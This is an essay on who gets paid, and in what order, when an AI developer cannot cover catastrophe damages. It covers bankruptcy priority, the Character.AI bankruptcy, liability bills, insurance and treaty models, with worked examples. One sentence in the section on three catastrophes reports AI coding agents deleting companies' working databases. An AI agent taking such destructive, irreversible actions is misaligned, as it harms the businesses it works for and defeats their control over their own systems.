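Congress has made one exception for injured people. Since 2005, claims for death or injury caused by a drunk driver or boat operator have had priority over other unsecured claims, such as the driver's credit card debt. Someone paralysed by a defective product still ranks equally with the manufacturer's office suppliers.

Suppose an AI developer goes bankrupt and its assets sell for $20 billion. It owes $8 billion to secured lenders, $2 billion for bankruptcy costs, wages and taxes, $10 billion to unsecured suppliers and bondholders, and $40 billion to victims. Under present law, the first two groups are paid in full, which leaves $10 billion for $50 billion of unsecured claims. Victims, suppliers and bondholders therefore each get 20% of what they are owed. The table compares this with three other rankings.

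| Ranking | Victim owed $50,000 | Secured lenders | Other unsecured creditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | $10,000 | 100% | 20% |
| A quarter of each secured loan becomes unsecured | About $11,500 | 81% | 23% |
| Victims ahead of other unsecured creditors | $12,500 | 100% | Nothing |
| Victims ahead of secured lenders too | $22,500 | Nothing | Nothing |

In this example, victims gain only a little from being paid before suppliers and bondholders, because victims already hold four-fifths of the unsecured claims. They gain much more from being paid before the secured lenders, though this would make no difference if the developer had borrowed nothing against its assets.

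### Why a class action probably wouldn't help

Without a bankruptcy, victims might try to stop the race for money by bringing a single class action that binds all of them and divides a "limited fund" among them. The US Supreme Court made this very difficult in Ortiz v. Fibreboard (1999).

Fibreboard, an asbestos manufacturer, had agreed with its insurers and the claimants' lawyers on a settlement of about $1.5 billion, from which class members could not opt out. The Court held that a class without opt-outs requires proof that the claims exceed the money available, even when the fund is valued at its maximum. It also required that the whole fund go to the claimants and be divided fairly among them.

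The settlement failed on all three points. The lower courts had largely accepted the limit the parties negotiated. Fibreboard, worth about $235 million, would have contributed only $500,000 of its own money and kept almost everything else. The class left out many people with claims and combined claimants with conflicting interests, such as people who were already ill and people who might become ill later.

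An AI catastrophe could raise the same problems. A developer that was still in business would have no fixed maximum value, and people with latent injuries and people whose homes had burned down would need separate lawyers.

Bankruptcy can bring all the claims together, but the law behind Manville-style trusts, which protect future claimants, applies only to asbestos. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in the Purdue Pharma case that a bankruptcy plan can't release a third party from liability unless the claimants consent. Victims of an AI developer could therefore still sue a large investor or partner that shared the blame. But it would have less reason to pay into a trust, because paying wouldn't reliably end the lawsuits against it.

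### Should injury victims rank above lenders?

Several legal scholars think the Bankruptcy Code treats victims unfairly. A bank chooses its borrowers, checks their accounts and charges more interest on loans that look risky, but a person hurt by a borrower's product has done none of this. LoPucki, in *The Unsecured Creditor's Bargain* (1994), argued that a secured loan is in effect a deal between a company and its lender at the expense of people who never agreed to it, and that involuntary creditors, such as these victims, should be paid first.

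Bebchuk and Fried's *The Uneasy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy* (1996) makes a milder proposal to give secured lenders only partial priority, for example by treating a fixed fraction of each loan as unsecured. In the second row of the table, a quarter of each loan is treated as unsecured.

The usual objection to paying injury victims before secured lenders is that credit would become more expensive or disappear. Schwarcz, in *The Easy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy* (1997), argued that secured loans often keep a struggling company alive, which also helps its unsecured creditors. Lenders who can't estimate the risk of a huge injury claim might refuse to lend even to careful companies.

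The cost would depend on how likely a disaster is. If the developer in the example had a 0.5% chance each year of causing one, and its lenders would then lose the whole $8 billion, they would need to charge about half a percentage point more in interest, or $40 million a year. Supporters of the change would consider this an advantage, because the developer would pay for some of the risk it creates and its lenders would have a reason to demand insurance or better safety measures.

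In practice, companies can also get around the rule. An AI developer can rent its chips from a cloud company instead of borrowing money to buy them. The chips then belong to the cloud company, so victims can't claim them, whatever their rank. LoPucki himself later described such methods in *The Death of Liability* (1996). Ranking victims above lenders still seems fairer than present law, but it would probably get victims less money than the table suggests.

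### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and other families filed similar suits. Early in 2026, the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that Garcia's case ended in October.

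The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12. According to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*, chief executive Colin Adams blamed high legal costs, the struggle to make a profit and potential investors' worries about the lawsuits. Adams also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

The company had financial problems besides the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from Adams's declaration, which the news site 404 Media had obtained. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, and by August it was losing $8–9 million a month.

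Character.ai auctioned its assets on December 1. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the winning bid for the platform, worth over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

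The first bid for Character.AI included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney's $20 million payment brings the total to $44.7 million. The company entered bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

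The creditors won't receive all of the $44.7 million. If the company keeps losing $8–9 million a month until the sales close around December 31, it will have used up $21–23 million since it filed, and the bankruptcy lawyers and bankers have to be paid too. Any cash it already had would help, but Disney signed a prepayment agreement with the company before the bankruptcy, so part of the $20 million may already be gone.

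Under the general rules, a family whose lawsuit is still pending, or whose settlement the company hasn't paid, has an unsecured claim for compensation. That claim ranks behind those of any secured lender and the costs of the bankruptcy, and equally with those of ordinary suppliers. State penalties meant as punishment would rank lower in a liquidation.

No proposal for the families' claims appears to be public yet. Bot Mutiny found nothing about them in the early filings it reviewed, and as of October 14 no official committee represented unsecured creditors. The announcement of the auction result, which calls the sale a success for "all of our stakeholders", doesn't mention victims. The court would normally deal with their claims after the sale, when it approves a plan for distributing the proceeds.

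Families generally won't be able to claim from the new owner instead. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces the court's notice, which describes a sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". Courts can make exceptions. In 2016 a federal appeals court let some owners of defective General Motors cars sue the company that had bought the business in 2009, because the owners had not received proper notice of the sale. Some families may do better by suing someone solvent, as Garcia did by including Google in her lawsuit.

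Safety and privacy also conflict with the creditors' interest in a high sale price. On November 20, a coalition of state attorneys general asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. They cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data. If the judge agrees, there will be less to sell and probably less money for the victims.

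This conflict would be much worse after an AI catastrophe. The model that caused the disaster might be the developer's most valuable asset, and the victims would have a financial interest in seeing it sold to the highest bidder.

### How much would the proposals add?

None of the main proposals guarantees victims a particular sum. The amounts below come from existing schemes for other risks or, where no suitable scheme exists, are invented. They are compared with a loss the size of Hurricane Katrina's.

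| Proposal | Illustrative amount | Share of a $125 billion loss | Is there a payment order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for everyone who developed the model | $4 billion more from a second developer | 3% | No |
| Shared residual liability | $60 billion from four other developers | 48% | No |
| Mandatory insurance | $500 million, as for a nuclear plant | 0.4% | Only if the law adds one |
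| Catastrophe bond | $1 billion | 0.8% | Depends on the contract |
| Government backing | $100 billion, as for terrorism insurance | 80% | Depends on the law |
| Global scheme | $411 million, based on a nuclear treaty | 0.3% | Depends on the treaty |

### Strict liability without a fund

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states. The bill would make lawsuits easier for victims to win, because they would not have to prove that a developer was careless or that its model was defective. It covers disasters that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

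Everyone who helped develop the model would be jointly liable, including the maker of a base model that another developer had modified. Suppose a disaster causes $40 billion in damage. The company that modified the model can pay $2 billion, and the original developer, which was 10% responsible, can pay $8 billion. If each owed only its own share, the victims would get $6 billion, with $2 billion from the company that modified the model and $4 billion from the original developer. Under joint liability, they could collect $10 billion.

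The bill also covers companies that control a developer through day-to-day management, so a large technology company couldn't avoid liability by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary. The bill exempts lenders, passive investors and businesses that only use the model, though victims can still sue those businesses under other laws.

But the bill doesn't require developers to hold insurance or any other assets, and it has no fund and no rule for dividing a shortfall. By making more claims valid, it could lower the percentage that each victim receives. If a developer has $10 billion and victims can prove negligence for only $20 billion of their $40 billion in losses, they receive 50% of their valid claims. If strict liability makes all $40 billion valid, they receive 25%. That may well be fairer to people who can't prove negligence, but much of the money they receive would otherwise have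 gone to people who can.

The bill gives victims six years to sue from when they discover an injury or should have discovered it. People who fall ill late can therefore still sue, but the developer may have no money left by then.

### Making other developers pay

Friedman's proposal would bring in more money. If one developer couldn't cover the damage, all the others would have to pay the rest, in shares based on how risky each company is. A formula could estimate that risk from factors such as computing power and revenue from AI products. This would give developers a financial reason to monitor each other.

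The proposal sets no total for compensation, because the amount depends on what the rest of the industry can pay. Four other developers with $15 billion each could add $60 billion. However, a catastrophe might also drive investors and customers away from those companies just when they had to pay.

Friedman suggests that the payments could be loans that the responsible developer would have to repay. This would discourage recklessness, but the other developers would also become creditors of the bankrupt company. Unless the law ranked their claims last, they could compete with the victims they had helped to pay.

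The proposal borrows from deposit insurance and from the state associations that pay claims when an insurance company fails. Those systems cap what each claimant can get, such as $250,000 per depositor at a bank, so they pay most small claims in full and leave large ones partly unpaid. Friedman doesn't adopt a cap or a payment order.

### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

A state could also require developers to carry liability insurance, which Weil proposes alongside strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Insurance money normally goes to the injured people whose claims the policy covers, so the developer's secured lenders can't take it.

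If a mandatory policy paid $500 million and only the 100,000 injured people from the earlier example could claim on it, they would get $5,000 each if the money were shared equally, a tenth of their awards. Without a rule for dividing the money, the first 10,000 people to collect their full awards would use up the whole policy. Some policies also pay the company's defence costs out of the same limit, so longer lawsuits leave less for victims.

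Weil would also let courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. This could make developers more careful, but the damages would go to the victims of the smaller accident. If the company later caused a catastrophe, it would have less money left to compensate the catastrophe's victims.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in investors who don't normally sell insurance. These investors put money into a trust and receive interest. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money to the bond's sponsor. Such bonds already cover hurricanes and earthquakes, and in 2025 the market was worth somewhat more than $50 billion. A single bond rarely exceeds about $1 billion.

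The money from a catastrophe bond is already in a trust when the disaster happens, so victims don't have to wait for a developer to sell its assets. But investors need a measurable trigger for the payout, which is easy to set for wind speed and much harder for damage caused by an AI system. The contract also has to send the money to victims. If it pays the developer instead, the money may become part of the bankruptcy estate, where secured lenders and lawyers can be paid before victims.

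### Governments and treaties

Only governments could cover most of a very large loss. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee based on the risk of their models. The fees would pay for safety research instead of accumulating in a fund, so money for victims would have to come from taxpayers.

Two existing American programs handle shortfalls differently. The federal terrorism insurance program covers up to $100 billion of insured losses a year, including the insurers' own share. If losses are larger, the Treasury works out a pro-rata reduction, which gives injured people no preference over the owners of damaged buildings. The Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents instead leaves the division to a court-approved plan.

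The European Union's new product liability directive covers software, including AI systems, put on the market after December 9, 2026. If the liable company is insolvent, member states may use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, preferably without public money, but they don't have to. Member states also decide how much victims receive and in what order.

A global scheme would matter most to victims in countries without a large AI industry or a government that can afford to compensate them. It would need a treaty, and the closest model is probably the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage. It was designed to add about 300 million special drawing rights (the $411 million in the table) to the compensation a country itself provides, assuming most countries with nuclear power joined.

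The treaty sets aside half of the international money for victims anywhere and the other half only for damage outside the country where the accident happened. A similar AI treaty would have to decide which country counts as the place of the accident if a company trains a model in one country, runs it on servers in a second and harms people in fifty others.

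## Which victims of an AI catastrophe should be paid first?

As of early December 2026, no law or published proposal appears to specify which victims of an AI catastrophe a fund should pay first. American politicians are still arguing about who, if anyone, owes the victims compensation. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents settle whether the developer or the user of an AI system has to pay for the harm it causes. A House Democrat has drafted a bill that would make developers easier to sue, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. An Illinois bill would instead protect developers who had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supports the bill, according to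 Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

Scholars have mostly left the order of payment open too. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019) propose industry-funded schemes for AI harms that courts handle badly. They mention coverage limits and means testing as possible tools, but decline to recommend which losses to cover. They also describe a fund that the legal scholar Pearl proposed for self-driving car crashes, which may be the closest thing to an AI priority rule. It would cover only deaths and injuries, and compensate them in full.

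*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes capping what developers owe for "Critical AI Occurrences", as nuclear law does for plant operators. Under such a cap, the money could fall short of victims' losses even if the developer could pay more. Any order of payment for AI victims has to be argued from precedents in nuclear law, oil spills and war claims.

### Three catastrophes with the same total

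An engineered disease would kill people or leave them ill for years, and governments would pay for much of the treatment. An attack on a power grid would probably kill far fewer, but it would spoil food in millions of homes and stop factories. A failure in financial or business software might injure nobody. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists cases from 2025 and 2026 in which AI coding agents deleted companies' working databases. A faulty update to a widely used model could do similar damage to many customers at once.

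The table gives invented claims for each event, in billions of dollars. Each total is $40 billion, and the fund again holds $10 billion.

| Claims for | Engineered disease | Attack on the grid | Software failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death and serious injury | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Other losses of individuals | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Small businesses | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Large businesses | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Governments and insurers | 20 | 10 | 10 |

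The disease has 10,000 bereaved families with awards of $500,000 and 200,000 long-term patients with awards of $50,000. The grid attack has 2,000 deaths and serious injuries at $500,000 each, and 5 million households that lost $1,000 each. In the software failure, 2 million savers lost an average of $2,500. (Real claims for the software failure might be much smaller, because American courts often reject claims for purely financial losses.)

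Here is what four possible orders would pay:

| Order | Engineered disease | Attack on the grid | Software failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pro rata | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Death and serious injury first | 67% for them, nothing for others | 100% for them, 23% for others | 25% for everyone |
| Individuals and small businesses first | 56% for them, nothing for others | 100% for them, nothing for others | 100% for them, nothing for others |
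| Governments and insurers last | 50% for everyone else | 33% for everyone else | 33% for everyone else |

No single order of payment works well in all three scenarios. Paying injury claims first makes a huge difference after the disease and costs other claimants little after the grid attack, but it does nothing for a pensioner who lost her savings in the software failure. Paying individuals and small businesses first would help the pensioner, but after the disease it would make long-term patients share their priority with shops that lost sales.

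### Death and serious injury first

After the disease, this order would raise a bereaved family's payment from $125,000 to about $333,000, and a long-term patient's from $12,500 to about $33,000. Governments and insurers would lose $5 billion, and businesses and people with other losses would lose $1.25 billion.

When the catastrophe is a disease, it is hard to decide who counts as seriously hurt. Suppose another 10 million people had mild infections and valid claims for $500 each. If the law treated every infection as an injury, the first class would grow by $5 billion and its payment percentage would fall from 67% to 50%. Lawmakers could limit the class to deaths, permanent disabilities and illnesses that last more than, say, six months. Somebody who was ill for five months might reasonably object, but a fund this short of money needs a cutoff.

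Health agencies would get nothing back for vaccines and tests, so a poor agency might limit them while the disease was still spreading. The fund could avoid this by paying for urgent work directly, as with clean-up after a nuclear accident.

### A flat early payment to every individual

A flat payment is fast because the fund only has to check that someone suffered a loss, not how large it was. The UN Compensation Commission made flat payments of $2,500 to people who had fled. American nuclear law also provides for emergency assistance payments. Brown (2021), writing for a group of energy contractors, counts these among the law's benefits to the public.

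A flat payment helps people with small losses the most, at the expense of people with very large ones. After the grid attack, paying every individual $1,000 would take $5 billion and compensate the 5 million households in full. If the fund then divided the rest pro rata, someone with a spinal injury and a $500,000 award would receive about $72,000, compared with $125,000 without the flat payment. It's hard to defend reducing that person's compensation by $53,000 to cover other people's spoiled food.

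That is a good reason to reserve the early payment for people who were injured or whose losses are large enough to threaten their ability to pay for rent or food. The fund should also deduct the early payment from the final award, so that paying early mainly affects when people receive money rather than how much they receive.

Emergency payments also require ready cash. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates that the first catastrophe bonds for AI could hold $350 million to $500 million, enough to pay 35,000 to 50,000 people $10,000 each. A bond triggered by a measurable event could release the money quickly, but one that waits for a court to award damages could take years. The article also suggests combining the two, so that the money would move into escrow quickly but be paid out only after a court had confirmed liability. This would be too slow for an emergency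 payment.

### The people in greatest need

Need is probably the best guide after the software failure. Two people might each have lost $2,500, but only one has other savings. An order based on need would favour the person without savings, as well as uninsured people and those whose governments offer little support, but people who had saved carefully would wait longer.

Means testing everyone would be slow and expensive, though. If checking a household's finances cost $200, checking all 2 million savers would cost $400 million, or 8% of their losses. The fund could instead check only people who asked for a hardship payment, much as the September 11th fund moved people in severe financial hardship up the line. If 5% of the savers asked, the checks would cost $20 million. Some people in need wouldn't apply, especially if the form was long, so the fund would have to accept simple evidence such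 as an eviction notice.

### Small businesses before large ones

A shop closed for a month may fail, while a supermarket chain can borrow. In the grid attack, 100,000 small firms lose $40,000 each and 1,000 large firms lose $20 million each. Under pro-rata payment, each small firm would get $10,000. If the fund paid the small firms in full and then everyone else pro rata, the large firms would recover 16.7% of their losses instead of 25%.

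But if the cutoff for "small" is 50 employees, a firm with 49 might be paid in full while a competitor with 51 receives a sixth of its loss. The fund can avoid this by paying the first $40,000 of every business's loss. That would cost only $40 million more than paying the small firms alone, because there are few large ones. The large firms would still recover just under 17% of their losses.

An electricity company may be among the large businesses with claims, and other victims may be waiting for it to restore power. A percentage of its award, paid years later, is a poor way to fund repairs to the grid. An emergency government loan would be quicker and wouldn't reduce what the fund could pay other victims.

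### Insurers and governments last

After the disease, making governments and insurers wait would raise everyone else's payment from 25% to 50%. Taxpayers and people who buy insurance would bear the cost, which spreads it much more widely than leaving it with the victims.

Pearl's proposal is more generous to insurers. It would let car insurers recover what they had already paid a victim from the victim's award, which does no harm if the fund pays in full. But suppose the fund could pay only half of a $50,000 award, and the insurer had already paid the victim $20,000. The insurer would take back $20,000 of the fund's $25,000 payment, and the victim would end up with $25,000 in total, the same as someone without insurance.

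Insurers could answer that if they always come last, they will charge more for AI risks or stop covering them. Some might even fail, because a faulty model update hits many of their customers at the same time. Xu and colleagues show this with a simple model. Suppose the average loss per customer is normally m, but with probability q a shared failure raises it to M. However many customers the insurer signs up, the standard deviation of its average loss stays above

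√(q(1 − q)) × (M − m)

With a 1% chance of a shared failure, and average losses per customer of $1,000 in a normal year and $100,000 in a bad one, the expected loss is $1,990 per customer but the standard deviation is about $9,850. Adding customers doesn't reduce the risk from a shared failure, so Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or public support for these losses.

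Putting insurers last would make them a little more likely to fail. However, a customer whose insurer failed before paying would still have a claim against the fund and would keep their own place in the order. The rule should demote only claims for money that an insurer has paid out.

Government penalties should also be among the last claims paid. The Future of Life Institute's model bill lets a state's attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no such limit when the harm involves critical infrastructure. The bill has no rule on whether victims' damages are paid before those penalties, so after an attack on the power grid, a state could compete with its own residents for the developer's money.

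### When a government's claim pays for clinics

Kuwait was rich enough to wait until 2022 for its final payment. But a low-income country that has spent its health budget on emergency clinics may have to close ordinary ones, and its people would then bear the loss that the rule was meant to place on their government.

Some victims may have no other route to compensation. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, warns that relying on private insurance could deepen inequality in countries with weak insurance markets and courts. People without medical records or a lawyer may never file a claim, but they still use the local clinic and water supply.

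A fund could therefore pay poor states' claims for essential services before businesses' claims, and pay those states' other claims last. It would need a simple test of which states are poor, and might use whether a state pays the lowest rate of dues to the United Nations. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage uses this rate to exempt countries from contributing, provided they also have no nuclear reactors.

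Governments might relabel other spending as health care or keep the money. The UN Compensation Commission had no proper assurance that the payments it sent through governments reached claimants. The fund could pay suppliers directly, or release the money in instalments as auditors confirmed that a clinic was open or a water plant was running.

### Money that only foreign victims can claim

An AI catastrophe could easily hurt more people abroad than in the country whose courts divide the money. The *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2025) addresses a milder form of this problem and provides for two layers of money. The country with the nuclear plant normally makes at least 300 million special drawing rights available. If that isn't enough, the other members add public money, which could total about another 300 million.

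Half of that public money is open to all victims. The treaty reserves the other half for damage outside the country where the plant is that the first half hasn't covered. The next table shows the effect if claims come to 900 million at home and 300 million abroad, and each pot pays its claimants pro rata (amounts in millions of special drawing rights).

| Money | Victims at home | Victims abroad |
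|---|---|---|
| 300 from the country with the plant | 225 | 75 |
| 150 of international money, open to all | 112.5 | 37.5 |
| 150 of international money, for damage abroad | 0 | 150 |
| Total | 337.5, or 37.5% of claims | 262.5, or 87.5% of claims |

A single pool would have paid everyone 50%. The reserved half protects foreign victims, who depend on another country's institutions, even if the resulting difference in payments looks excessive. Normally, only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear the claims, and that country's law determines how to divide the money. The IAEA explains that fair division might be impossible if courts in several countries gave judgments about the same accident. The treaty forbids discrimination by nationality or residence, but judges and lawmakers could still favour the kinds of loss most common at home.

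The treaty drops the reservation if the country with the plant has committed in advance at least 600 million of its own, to be paid without discrimination. In the example, the total would then be 900 million and everyone would receive 75%. Domestic victims would get twice as much as before and foreign victims slightly less, which gives a government a reason to provide more.

The international money covers damage in member countries and some damage at sea, but a victim in a country that never joined would normally get none of it. Poor countries without reactors can join without contributing. An AI treaty could make the same offer to poor countries without large AI companies.

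It would be harder to say where an AI accident happened. Since the reservation protects victims from the country that divides the money, it makes sense to treat the country whose courts run the fund as the "home" country, wherever the developer trained the model. Reserving a fixed half of the money for foreign victims makes less sense, because if 95% of the victims of a disease lived abroad, half might be far too little to protect them. A guarantee that foreign victims receive at least the same percentage as home victims with similar injuries would be more exact, though easier for the home country to manipulate.

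### The same sum in every country?

Suppose the disease keeps two nurses from working for five years. One earned $80,000 a year and is awarded $400,000, while the other earned $4,000 a year and is awarded $20,000. A fund that pays 25% of each award gives them $100,000 and $5,000, or fifteen months' pay each. A flat payment of $10,000 would replace about six weeks' pay for the first nurse and two and a half years' pay for the second.

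There are precedents both for paying victims the same amount whatever their country and for paying them different amounts. The UN Compensation Commission offered the same fixed sums to people from every country, and the law firm CMS has suggested a scale for AI injuries under which people with the same harm would in principle receive the same payment. But Faure notes in the Loyola Consumer Law Review that compensation for disaster victims differs remarkably even between European countries.

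Adjusting payments to local prices can let a fund pay for more treatment. If $3,000 in a poor country buys care that costs $10,000 in a rich one, and 50,000 victims live in each, adjusted payments would cost $650 million instead of $1 billion. The fund could spend the other $350 million on more treatment. But an imported drug may cost as much in the poor country, and governments would argue over the price index. It would also be hard to explain to a family why the payment for their child's death was smaller than the payment for a death across the border.

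It seems fairer to give victims the same first payment and the same fixed payments for death or disability wherever they live, but to base compensation for lost wages and medical bills on local wages and prices. Most of the later money would still go to victims in rich countries. Capping the income counted in each claim, as Congress did at $200,000 a year for some September 11th claims, would limit the largest awards.

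### One scheme for $10 billion

The original example has 100,000 injured people with awards of $50,000, 5,000 firms with $3 million each and 10 governments with $2 billion each. A combined scheme could divide the $10 billion in this order:

1. Keep $2 billion, or 20%, for people who fall ill or claim late.
2. Pay each injured person $10,000 at once, which takes $1 billion.
3. Pay the rest of the injury awards, which takes $4 billion.
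4. Divide the remaining $3 billion pro rata among the firms.
5. Pay governments only if the firms have received everything.

Each injured person gets $50,000, each firm gets $600,000 and the governments get nothing. If the fund had kept the same reserve and paid everyone pro rata, each injured person would have received $10,000, each firm $600,000 and each government $400 million. So in this example, the extra $40,000 for each injured person comes entirely from the governments' share.

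The reserve would be enough to pay 40,000 late injury claims in full. If nobody claimed late, the reserve would go to the firms and bring their payments to $1 million each. If 80,000 people claimed late, each would get only $25,000, although the firms would already have received $3 billion. The fund could reduce the risk of underpaying late claimants by paying the firms in instalments over several years.

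One of the ten governments might be a poor state whose claim includes $500 million for clinics and water. If the fund paid that part before paying the firms, each firm would receive $500,000 instead of $600,000.

The scheme needs a change for the software failure, which has no injured people to pay first. If governments and insurers were paid last, $8 billion would cover 26.7% of everyone else's losses, and a saver who had lost $2,500 would get $667. If the fund first paid each saver $1,000, the same saver would get about $1,320 in total, and businesses would recover 21.4% of their losses. Lawmakers could provide for this from the start by giving the early payment to individuals with serious financial losses whenever few people are injured.

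### Ten times as many injured people

With a million injured people, injury awards alone come to $50 billion, five times the size of the fund. The fund can't complete the second step, because paying each injured person $10,000 would take $10 billion and only $8 billion is available. It has to reduce the payment to $8,000 each. If it paid people $10,000 as they applied, the first 800,000 would use up the money and the last 200,000 would get nothing.

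| | 100,000 injured people | 1 million injured people |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve for late claims | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Each injured person, at once | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Each injured person, in total | $50,000 (100%) | $8,000 (16%) |
| Each firm | $600,000 (20%) | Nothing |
| Each government | Nothing | Nothing |

If more than 160,000 people are injured, the fund can't pay the injury awards in full and the firms get nothing. If more than 800,000 are injured, it can't even make the first payment in full.

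Giving the injured priority also costs the other claimants much more. If the fund divided the $8 billion pro rata among all claimants, each injured person would receive about $4,700 and each firm about $282,000. Putting the injured first would give each of them another $3,300 and leave the firms with nothing. The poor state's clinics would also get nothing unless the fund ranked them with the injured. Paying the clinics' $500 million in full would cost each injured person $500.

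The flat payment can also disadvantage the people with the worst injuries. Suppose that 900,000 of the million have awards of $20,000 and the other 100,000 have awards of $320,000. A payment of $8,000 each covers 40% of an award in the first group and 2.5% in the second. A pro-rata rule among the injured would instead pay each person in the first group $3,200 and each person in the second $51,200.

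To avoid this, the fund could spend at most half of the available money on first payments. It would divide that half by the highest likely number of injured people and pay each person the result, up to $10,000. If it expected at most 400,000 people, it could safely pay the full $10,000. If it expected up to a million, it would pay $4,000 each and divide the other $4 billion in proportion to the unpaid injury awards. In total, the less seriously injured would receive about $5,400 each and the most seriously injured about $31,500.
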